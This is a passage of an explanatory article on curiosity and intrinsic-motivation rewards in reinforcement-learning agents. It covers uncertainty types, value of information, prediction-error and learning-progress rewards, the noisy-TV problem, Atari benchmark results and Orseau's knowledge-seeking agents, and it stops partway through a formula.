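# Epistemic Drive and Curiosity-Driven World-Model Learning in Artificial Agents

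## What it means for an agent to want knowledge

An epistemic drive, or curiosity in everyday language, is a motive to gain information that does not depend on any further use of that information. Psychologists study it in people and animals. Researchers in artificial intelligence build versions of it into software agents and robots, mainly to help them explore surroundings where success is rare and an agent that waits for success learns little. An agent can also seek information for purely practical reasons. For example, a delivery robot built only to arrive on time would still check a map. Much of the argument over curious machines is about how to distinguish curiosity from this practical interest in information.

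### Agents, rewards and world models

Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent receives an observation from its environment and responds with an action, which affects what it observes next. In noughts and crosses the observation is the whole grid, while in a video game it may be a few frames of pixels, from which the agent has to work out its situation. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. An untrained agent can start by acting at random.

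One of the agent's inputs is a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more frequent. Task reward is reward for achieving what the designer wants. *Natural curiosity* (2023), by the philosopher Jennifer Nagel, gives the example of a chess agent that gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Such a reward may arrive long after the move that earned it, so the agent also learns to estimate how much reward each action tends to lead to in the long run. A quiet move that sets up checkmate earns no immediate reward, but the agent learns to rank it highly.

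Intrinsic reward, by contrast, comes from the agent's own learning or predictions. For example, a designer might reward the agent whenever an observation differs from what it predicted, regardless of how this affects its chess score.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what they will observe next given their actions. Nagel illustrates the difference this makes with a driver who hears on the radio that roadworks have closed her usual exit. She can consider the alternatives and take an exit she has never used. A driver relying on habit alone would have to reach the closed exit several times before the habit wore off.

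An agent can acquire a good deal of knowledge without any intrinsic reward. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of games it played against itself. Nagel argues that it knows the best move in many late-game positions, because its ranking of the moves is correct and persists because the best move does lead to wins. Agents without intrinsic reward still have to explore, since one that always took the action it currently rated highest could miss a larger reward elsewhere. A crude remedy, called epsilon-greedy exploration, is to act at random a small percentage of the time. The random actions provide information, but the agent doesn't choose them for that purpose.

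### Uncertainty that looking can remove

An agent that aims at information needs some way of telling which gaps in its knowledge it can fill. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it, and a dictionary shows that the word means "head". Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it is due to chance and no amount of data removes it, so even the best available model yields only probabilities. An agent that sought out everything unpredictable could keep watching coin flips indefinitely without getting better at predicting them.

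Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the agent can measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict its fall better than chance. Uncertainty about the same toss can therefore be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two flatly contradictory models. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement among the remaining models, but almost zero if measured by how many remain.

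Whether more data can remove an uncertainty depends on where the data come from, so an agent that can choose where to look has an option that a passive learner lacks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with a world that has two regions and a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with even odds. In one region every label equals the hidden bit. In the other, where all the learner's data come from, the labels are fair coin flips independent of the bit. The learner would learn nothing about the bit from a million more samples of the coin-flip region, but a single sample from the other region would reveal it. Young also shows that when the data mix both regions, a learner with *n* samples gains almost nothing unless the informative region supplies at least about one sample in *n*.

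In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) think "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have had to cover more than two quantities. They propose to start from a decision instead, and define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. The agent should then measure uncertainty by variance if its penalty is squared error, and by entropy if it has to state probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic. So what an agent has reason to find out depends on the decision it faces.

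### The price of a peek

Suppose one of two closed boxes holds a prize worth 100 points. An agent may open one box and keep whatever is inside. It has no idea which box holds the prize, and its only goal is to get points. Before choosing, it may give up some points to look into the left box.

If it declines, it wins the prize half the time, for an expected 50 points. If it looks, it always learns where the prize is and ends up with 100 points minus the fee. So it pays any fee below 50, refuses any fee above 50, and at exactly 50 has no reason to prefer either course. Those 50 points are the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the general formula for a signal *s* about an unknown state *θ*, where *u*(*a*, *θ*) is the payoff of action *a*:

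value of *s* = E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *θ*) | *s*] ] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)]

The first term is the average payoff when the agent sees the signal and then picks its best action. The second is the payoff of the best action chosen without seeing the signal. The difference can never be negative, because an agent with free information can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Poh and Horvitz (2013) prove this for perfect information in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*. The value is zero when the information is irrelevant to the payoff.

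Small changes to the boxes change the price a lot. The table also gives the expected information gain, which measures how much the peek will shift the agent's beliefs on average. Settling a yes-or-no question at even odds takes one bit.

| The agent's situation | Expected points without the peek | Expected points with a free peek | Highest fee it will pay | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
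| Even odds, peek always accurate | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Even odds, peek accurate 75% of the time | 50 | 75 | 25 | 0.19 bits |
| 90% sure of the left box, peek always accurate | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 90% sure of the left box, peek accurate 75% of the time | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0.07 bits |
| One 75% peek already taken at even odds, a second independent one on offer | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0.14 bits |
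| Even odds, choice of box already final, peek always accurate | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the last three rows, the agent would learn something but would give up nothing to learn it. When it is 90% sure of the left box and an unreliable peek points to the right, its confidence in the left box drops to 75%, so it still opens the left box. The second 75% peek, which Liang sets as an exercise, has no value for a similar reason. If it agrees with the first peek, the agent keeps its choice, and if it disagrees, the odds return to even and switching boxes gains nothing.

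If the agent also receives an intrinsic reward of 10 points per bit, it will give up as many as 60 points for the accurate peek at even odds. It will give up as many as 10 for the same peek after its choice is final, when knowing the answer can't win it anything. In each case, the epistemic drive adds 10 points to the most the agent will give up.

Inferring such a drive from the points an agent gives up for information takes care, however. The 50-point limit assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it values an even chance of 100 points at 50. Poh and Horvitz note that without this assumption, the price of information generally differs from the difference in expected payoff. If the agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its points, it values an even chance of 100 points the same as a certain 25. It will then give up as many as 75 points to be sure of the prize, even with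 no curiosity, because it is averse to risk.

### Behaviour, drive and terminal goal

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it serves another goal. For the agent that cares only about points, knowing where the prize is can be at most an instrumental goal.

Discussions of curious machines often conflate information-seeking behaviour, a drive to seek information, and knowledge as a terminal goal. Information-seeking behaviour is anything an agent observably does to find things out, such as peeking, exploring, asking questions or running tests. A drive is something inside the agent, produced by training or evolution, that makes it seek information whether or not the information will be useful. Knowledge is a terminal goal for an agent when it plans to gain knowledge for its own sake, so that it would give up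 other things it wants in order to know more. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes the same distinctions in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

Suppose an onlooker sees an agent give up 20 points for the accurate peek at even odds. An agent that wants only the prize would do this, and so would one that values knowledge above all else. Both hypotheses predict the choice, so by Bayes' rule the observation favors neither. The same holds for exploring a maze or questioning a stranger, whenever what the agent learns might help it get something it already wants. A commenter on Soares's post adds that an agent that has learned to explore optimally may look curious to a naive observer while it places "zero intrinsic value on information".

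More telling evidence comes from cases where the two kinds of agent would act differently, such as giving up a reward for information the agent cannot use. In experiments that Nagel describes, rhesus monkeys gave up juice to learn the outcomes of gambles they could not affect, and they gave up more when the odds were closer to even. The amount of juice they gave up rose with the number of bits they would learn, even though the information had no value for the gamble. An epistemic drive would produce this pattern.

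Even this sort of evidence has other explanations. Information that seems useless when an agent gets it can become useful later. In another experiment Nagel reports, rats raised in cages with toys and tunnels escaped from a mock predator by a hidden route, while rats from bare cages failed to do so within the three minutes allowed. Habit is another possible explanation, particularly for artificial agents. An agent without a world model that has trained in rooms where peeking usually leads to reward may keep peeking for a while in a room where it never does, because the agent has not yet fully updated its old estimates.

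Even if an agent has an epistemic drive, it may not have knowledge as a terminal goal. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* illustrates this with hunger. The function of hunger is to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal may simply have an urge to eat the thing in front of it, with no thought of nutrients. Likewise, an urge to sniff, approach and look could bring in knowledge without the animal representing knowledge as its goal. For an artificial agent, the reward that shaped it in training may differ from what the finished agent aims at when it makes plans. An intrinsic reward in the training code is therefore good evidence of a drive, but weaker evidence about the agent's goals.

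Psychologists and philosophers have a version of this dispute about animals. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist working in the 1950s and 1960s, distinguished perceptual curiosity, which aims at stimulation that carries information, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge. He thought animals had only the perceptual kind. Nagel replies that animal curiosity also aims at knowledge, because it is an appetite for surprise and animals learn from what surprises them. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* holds that curiosity motivates investigation directly, so the animal need not represent knowledge at all.

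Researchers disagree about where an epistemic drive belongs in an artificial agent. Many engineers add it to the task reward as a bonus. Some theorists have studied an idealised agent whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. Active inference, a framework that began in neuroscience, combines information gain and preferred outcomes in a single quantity. Others hold that a capable agent needs no such drive because it will work out when information is worth gathering. Their critics answer that an agent may need curiosity to become that capable.

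## Curiosity as an added reward

Engineers usually add curiosity to an agent because its task reward comes too rarely to learn from. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, point out that an agent will seldom reach its goal by chance except in the simplest environments. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure in a maze of rooms full of traps, became the standard hard case. Burda, Edwards and colleagues report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

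A designer could place smaller rewards along the way, but that takes work for every new task. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) think this is impractical for a robot that should eventually learn thousands of tasks, especially since a task that looks easy to its designers may be hard for the robot. Their model is small children, who play for the sake of playing and pick up skills they need later. Intermediate rewards can also lead an agent into a dead end. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity helps with such deceptive rewards, because a curious agent can ignore them while it builds up a variety of skills.

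So the engineers reward the agent for learning as well. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at each step as

total reward = task reward + *β* × intrinsic reward

where *β* sets how much the intrinsic part counts. The agent in the earlier example with the two boxes, which received 10 points per bit, had a *β* of 10. The learning algorithm treats the sum like any other reward. As the agent gets to know its surroundings, the intrinsic part should shrink and leave the task reward to shape the final behaviour. Whether it does shrink depends on how the designer measures learning, and most of the research has been about that.

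### Surprise, boredom and learning progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began by rewarding an agent in proportion to its world model's prediction errors. Schmidhuber (2010) dates this system to 1990, and he published it in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). As the model learned from observations it had predicted wrongly, similar situations earned less reward and the agent turned to something else, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

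Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, found a flaw in his own scheme of rewarding the agent for the model's prediction errors. If the environment is partly random, the model keeps making errors about the random parts, so the agent keeps earning reward there even though the model cannot improve. He therefore defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and rewarded the agent for improvements in the model's predictions.

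The new system had a second network, the confidence module, which learned to estimate the size of the world model's error in each situation. Both networks learned from every observation, and the agent earned reward in proportion to the change in the model's estimated reliability. The agent used a standard reinforcement learning method to learn which actions led to the most improvement over time. Schmidhuber tested this in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, some of which responded at random. The world model's error on the predictable responses fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve.

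Oudeyer and Kaplan applied the idea to robotics, where chance is not the only cause of unpredictability. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner describe a robot that earns reward for prediction error and discovers that it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require data on every physical property of the robot's body and the wall. The robot never gets all of this data, so its predictions keep failing and it keeps hitting the wall for the reward.

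Their alternative is to reward learning progress, the fall in the model's error rate. A simple version compares the error rate now with the error rate a short while ago, but this can reward a robot just for switching activities. Suppose a robot mispredicts 80% of the time when it grips objects and 20% of the time when it follows them with its camera. When it switches from gripping to following, its error rate drops by 60 percentage points though it has learned nothing, and it could earn this reward repeatedly by switching back and forth. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compare error rates only between similar situations. They put a robot with this kind of reward on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. It started with what was easy to learn, moved on to harder things, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing.

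Oudeyer and Kaplan also classified such rewards, and *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises their typology. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based rewards depend on how well it can reach goals it sets itself. The rewards in this section are all knowledge-based.

### Five ways to measure learning

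In the formulas below, *o* is the current observation, *a* the action and *o*′ the next observation.

An agent that earns prediction error receives the surprise of each observation, the negative log of the probability its world model gave it:

*r* = −log *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*)

If the model outputs a single predicted image instead of probabilities, designers use the squared distance between the predicted image and the real one as the reward. This takes little extra computation, since the agent has to make the prediction anyway. But the agent earns the reward for any large error, and Burda and colleagues list four causes of large errors. Only the first, a shortage of similar examples, is a good reason to explore. The others are chance, a model that lacks the information or the capacity to predict the outcome, and a training process that fails to find the best available model.

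Learning progress, in its simplest form, is the error on an observation before the model learns from it, minus the error on the same observation afterwards:

*r* = error before the update − error after the update

This removes most of the reward for noise. The agent still gets some reward for memorising it, because a model that has just trained on a random outcome will usually give that outcome a higher probability. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress in environments as large as theirs.

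A designer can also reward information gain itself. If *θ* stands for the unknown facts about the environment and *D* for the data so far, the reward is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

*r* = KL( *p*(*θ* | *D*, *o*′) ‖ *p*(*θ* | *D*) )

The agent applies Bayes' rule, then averages the log of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. On this measure, the agent earns nothing for observing pure chance, but it earns something for every fact it can learn, however trivial, so it could collect reward indefinitely by measuring the shapes of pebbles. The calculation is also infeasible for a large neural network, which would need a probability distribution over all its parameters, so designers have to use approximations.

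One approximation is to train several world models on the same data, starting from different random parameters, and to reward the agent where they disagree:

*r* = variance of the models' predictions for (*o*, *a*)

Where data are plentiful, the models should converge on the same prediction. For a random outcome, that prediction is the average, so the disagreement disappears even though the outcome stays unpredictable. However, training several models takes more computation than training one, and the agent can still earn reward for disagreement that comes from the models' initial parameters rather than from uncertainty that more data would reduce.

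Random network distillation (RND) makes no attempt to predict the environment. Burda and colleagues take a neural network *g* with random parameters, which they never change, and use it to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network *ĝ* learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has met, and its error is the reward:

*r* = ‖ *ĝ*(*o*′) − *g*(*o*′) ‖²

The error tends to be small for observations that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones. *g* always gives the same output for the same input, so chance plays no part in the task *ĝ* learns. The reward therefore measures how unfamiliar an observation looks, and an unfamiliar pattern of static can produce as large a reward as an unfamiliar room.

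### Two coins

These measures can differ greatly, as an example with two coins shows. The agent knows that one coin is fair. It knows nothing about the bias of the other and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely.

On the first flip, the model gives heads a probability of one half for both coins. Whichever side comes up, the surprise is −log₂(½), or 1 bit. An agent rewarded for prediction error would therefore have no preference between the coins.

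After the fair coin lands, the agent believes just what it believed before, so its information gain is 0 bits. After the other coin lands on heads, high probabilities of heads become more credible. If *θ* is the coin's probability of heads, the agent's belief changes from a flat density of 1 to a density of 2*θ*, and the information gain is

∫₀¹ 2*θ* log₂(2*θ*) d*θ* = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits

By symmetry, tails gives the same result, so 0.28 bits is also the expected information gain. The other 0.72 bits of surprise come from chance and would remain, on average, even for someone who knew the coin's exact bias.

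The table gives the expected reward per flip, including for the unknown coin after it has come up heads 50 times in 100 flips. Learning progress here is the fall in surprise about the flip the agent has just seen. Disagreement is the variance in the probability of heads across models drawn from the agent's beliefs.

| Intrinsic reward | Fair coin, any flip | Unknown coin, first flip | Unknown coin, after 50 heads in 100 flips |
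|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Learning progress | 0 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.083 | 0.002 |

The figure of 0.42 bits overstates the agent's learning progress about fivefold because the agent tests itself on the flip it has just learned from. Seeing one head raises the probability it gives to heads from a half to two thirds. That makes the head it saw much less surprising, but the expected surprise of the next flip falls only from 1 bit to 0.92.

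RND is missing from the table because it would reward both coins in the same way. If the agent sees only which side is up, both sides soon become familiar and the reward fades, possibly long before the agent has a good estimate of the unknown coin's bias.

### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for its prediction error can keep flipping a fair coin forever and receive 1 bit of reward per flip. It would receive 3 bits per roll from a fair eight-sided die, and 200 bits per frame from a screen with 200 pixels, each black or white at random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which such an agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

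A better world model doesn't solve this problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that even with a perfect model, the expected reward for a random event equals its entropy, so the agent seeks out the events with the highest entropy. Learning can make the television relatively more attractive, because the reward for visiting a corridor falls to zero once the agent has fully learned it, while the reward for watching static stays as high as it was at the start.

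Pathak and colleagues give the milder example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that predicts every pixel will always be wrong about the leaves, even though they don't affect it. They think a curious agent should learn about what it can control and what can affect it, and ignore the rest.

### Playing without a score

Pathak and colleagues had their agent predict selected features of an image instead of its pixels. One network was trained to infer which action the agent had taken between two successive observations. Details such as leaves moving in the wind don't help identify the action, so training did not push the network to represent them. A second network predicted the features of the next observation from the current features and the action, and its squared error was the intrinsic reward.

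Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game in which the agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. The game's only reward was 1 point for finding the vest. When the shortest route took about 270 steps, an ordinary agent never learned to find the vest, while the curious agent found it every time. A rival method that approximates information gain averaged 46%, although it used a different learning algorithm. When the shortest route took 350 steps, the curious agent achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. The researchers ran each method only three times, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between always and never finding the vest is hard to attribute to chance. Agents given random numbers as the intrinsic reward never reached the vest.

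In another test, the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent that predicted features still achieved a perfect score on the 270-step task, while the one that predicted pixels did much worse. However, the agent could not influence this noise, which is the case the feature network is designed to handle.

Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on the game Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it could already predict. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through, where the jump takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Results on the third level showed a weakness of any reward that fades. An agent trained only on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third, but only 98 after further curiosity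 training on the third level. It had reached a point it couldn't pass and had little left to learn before that point, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse.

Burda and colleagues' large-scale study extended this to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. Withholding the end-of-game signal matters because an agent that gains from staying alive can score well in a game such as Breakout without being curious. The curious agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used learned features like those of Pathak and colleagues, and in 70% when they used features from a network with random, fixed parameters. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment.

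In a larger version of the experiment, the agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When two curious agents played each other in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did so well partly because designers arrange games so that players keep meeting something new as they improve. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scores points and also produces less familiar patterns of bricks. When score and novelty diverge, curious agents can do worse than a random one, as they did in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The results are good evidence that curiosity suits environments that people have built to be explored, but weaker evidence about other environments. A game score also doesn't measure how accurate the agent's world model has become.

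The same study tested the noisy television problem experimentally. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the end, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while an agent with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Learned features did not prevent the slowdown because the agent itself caused the changes on the screen.

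### Montezuma's Revenge

An agent rewarded for prediction error can be distracted by randomness already in a game, without anyone adding a noisy television. The version of Montezuma's Revenge that Burda and colleagues used sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so that agents can't simply memorise a winning sequence. Their agent went back and forth across the boundary between two rooms, where a random repeat determined which room it ended up in. It scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward.

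RND avoided this trap because both rooms soon became familiar. It averaged 8,152 points, and Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to beat the average human score of 4,753 without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even agents trained without the game's score found more than half of the rooms. Each main experiment used about two billion frames of play.

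The effect was far from uniform across the six games they compared:

| Game | RND | No curiosity | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

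Burda and colleagues let the agent expect intrinsic reward to continue from one game into the next. If its expected future reward dropped to zero when a game ended, a curious agent would become too cautious to try a difficult jump towards an unexplored room. They didn't do the same for the score, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. They estimated future score and future intrinsic reward separately, then added the two estimates together.

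The agent still failed at problems that required a long plan. To finish the first level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on earlier doors, and the agent did this only rarely and by accident. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it would also jump back and forth over a moving skull, step between laser gates, and get on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are dangerous and hard to bring about. An intrinsic reward can evidently keep shaping an agent's behavior after the agent has run out of task rewards it can reliably get.

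### Rewards for reducible error

Recent work tries to reward an agent only for errors that more data would remove. In 2025, Hou, An and Du returned to learning progress. They train a second network to predict the average error that the world model made before its latest update, and the reward is this predicted error minus the current one. They use an average because a single earlier model might have predicted an observation well by luck, which would make the reward negative even though the agent had learned something. In their tests, agents with this reward explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher on Atari games with added noise than agents with earlier rewards. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. The proof rules out a reward that is too small for the information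 gained, but not one that is too large, as the learning-progress reward was for the unknown coin.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts with a reward that would take too much computation to calculate: at each step, the total fall in the model's error over everything the agent has visited. If we add up these rewards over a training run, counting late rewards as much as early ones, nearly all the terms cancel. Each visit then contributes only the model's error at the time of the visit minus the error that remains at the end of training.

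The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a network called the critic learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update:

*r* = current error − critic's estimate of the final error

If the critic always output zero, the reward would be Schmidhuber's original reward for prediction error. If it output the error after a single update, the reward would be the simple form of learning progress. For the fair coin, a perfect critic would output 1 bit, leaving no reward. For coins of unknown bias, it would output 0.72 bits on average, leaving an average reward of 0.28 bits, which equals the expected information gain.

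Bhaskara and Wang tested the reward in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the random side, next to the border, and moved for 35,000 steps. They measured the world model's error on the left half, averaged over five runs. They also tested two forms of RND, one based on the agent's position and the other on the patterns it saw.

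| Intrinsic reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, based on the patterns | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random movement | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, based on position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic stored as a table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
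| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True final error, supplied by the designers | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The critic was the most accurate and the fastest of the learned methods. Its error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for the better form of RND. Four of the other rewards did worse than no reward. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random movement is unusually effective in this grid because no walls keep the agent from drifting into the learnable half.

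They attribute the results to the critic sending the agent to the learnable half. But time spent there can't fully explain the results. The agent that sought out rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random agent and still ended with more than twice the error, while the agent with the table spent less time there and did better. The poor result for learning progress is also weak evidence about Schmidhuber's 1991 system, which used a trained confidence module rather than this version's single before-and-after comparison.

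If the critic underestimates the final error of a random cell, the agent keeps coming back, and each visit gives the critic another chance to correct the estimate. If it overestimates the final error of a learnable cell, the agent gets little reward there and is less likely to return, so the mistake may last longer. The estimate also includes error that remains because this particular model is unable to learn something. Bhaskara and Wang regard that as a sensible use of limited capacity, but it means the agent would treat a subject beyond its present model the same way as random noise. They haven't yet tried the method outside the grid.

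*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) addresses another way a curiosity reward can be too large. Its agent plans by imagining about 15 steps ahead with its world model. An agent that scores each imagined step by disagreement alone can count the same gap in its knowledge many times. If it plans to flip the unknown coin twice, it will expect 0.28 bits from each flip, or 0.56 in total. But it will already have learned something from the first flip, so it should expect only 0.20 bits from the second, or 0.48 in total.

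Conditional information gain (CIG) scores each step by what it would add to both the agent's past data and the earlier steps of the plan. This follows from the chain rule of information theory, by which the information in a whole plan is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so Joseph and colleagues use an ensemble of models and the reward

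*r* = log( disagreement + noise − overlap )

The noise term estimates how much of the models' error is due to chance, and it keeps small disagreements from having much effect. The overlap is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already account for. The agent finds it by checking whether the same models deviate from the average in the same directions at both steps. If they do, observing the first outcome would largely resolve the disagreement about the second.

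Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on twelve tasks, with no task reward and five runs for each method and task. Half the tasks were grid puzzles with keys, doors and obstacles, and half involved simulated robots. Five tasks included a noisy television that responded to the agent's actions. On the three grid puzzles with a television, every method except CIG and Plan2Explore fell to almost no successes. Plan2Explore uses the same ensemble as CIG but scores each step separately. The methods that failed included RND and the feature-based reward of Pathak and colleagues.

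CIG did better than Plan2Explore on all three, and on one of the puzzles without a television it had about ten times as many successes. It also had the highest average score over all twelve tasks. Since the two methods share their models and training, the difference must come from the reward. In a test with a four-legged robot in a maze, the agent took longer to explore when Joseph and colleagues removed the overlap term. Removing the noise term as well made no clear difference.

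Joseph and colleagues describe both ensemble methods as immune to the television by design, but their results don't fully support this. Plan2Explore explored less of the robot maze when a television was present, as one would expect if the models need time to agree about noise. CIG also did worse than other methods on some tasks. On one grid puzzle without a television, a method that seeks out varied states had about twice as many successes as CIG. On a button puzzle with a television, the best result came from multiplying Plan2Explore's reward by a bonus for novelty within the current attempt, and they have no clear explanation for this. CIG's advantage was largest where successive steps tend to probe the same gap in the model's knowledge, as when a robot is still learning to walk. They have tested CIG only with short imagined plans, and the computation needed to measure overlap grows with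 the cube of the plan's length.

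## Knowledge as the agent's only goal

The methods described so far approximate information gain, and most of their designers intended it to supplement a task reward. A small group of theorists has studied an agent whose only goal is information gain, which it calculates exactly. No computer could fully run such a knowledge-seeking agent, so what they know about it comes mainly from proofs.

They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, roughly every program that could be turning its actions into its observations. Before AIXI has any data, each extra bit in a program's length halves the weight AIXI gives it. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses and allowing for its possible later actions.

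Laurent Orseau, then a computer scientist at AgroParisTech in Paris, argued in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because a teacher has to define its rewards. He kept AIXI's hypotheses and planning but replaced reward with knowledge as the agent's goal. He placed the new agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which uses the same kind of prior to predict observations but takes no actions.

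### Ruling out worlds

Orseau's agent assumes that the environment is deterministic, so each hypothesis either predicts every observation exactly or turns out to be false. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give its utility for a history *h* of actions and observations as

*u*(*h*) = −*ρ*(*h*)

where *ρ*(*h*) is the total prior weight of the hypotheses consistent with *h*. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and acts so that as little weight as possible survives by then. Suppose it has eight equally likely hypotheses. An experiment that splits them four against four reduces the surviving weight from 1 to ½. If all eight predict the same result, the weight stays at 1 and the experiment is worthless to the agent.

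In a deterministic world, this amounts to seeking information. If the agent assigned probability *p* to an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every hypothesis consistent with that observation by 1/*p*. The divergence of the new beliefs from the old is therefore log(1/*p*), which is also the surprise of the observation. Orseau proved that, for a class of planning horizons, the agent eventually does as well as the best possible knowledge seeker in its environment.

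In a world with chance, however, the agent has the noisy-TV problem, because it counts any improbable observation as a success. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trace the problem to the formula for the probability of an observation *e*:

*ξ*(*e*) = Σ *w*(*ν*) × *ν*(*e*)

Here *w*(*ν*) is the weight of hypothesis *ν*, and *ν*(*e*) is the probability that *ν* gives to *e*. The total can be low because the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true or because the true hypothesis is noisy, and the 2011 agent treats the two cases alike. Orseau concedes this in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He says the agent may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

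### Three buttons

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, removed this flaw with an agent called KL-KSA, short for Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent. It maximises the expected divergence of its future beliefs from its present ones:

expected information = Σ over *ν* of *w*(*ν*) × Σ over *e* of *ν*(*e*) log₂( *ν*(*e*) / *ξ*(*e*) )

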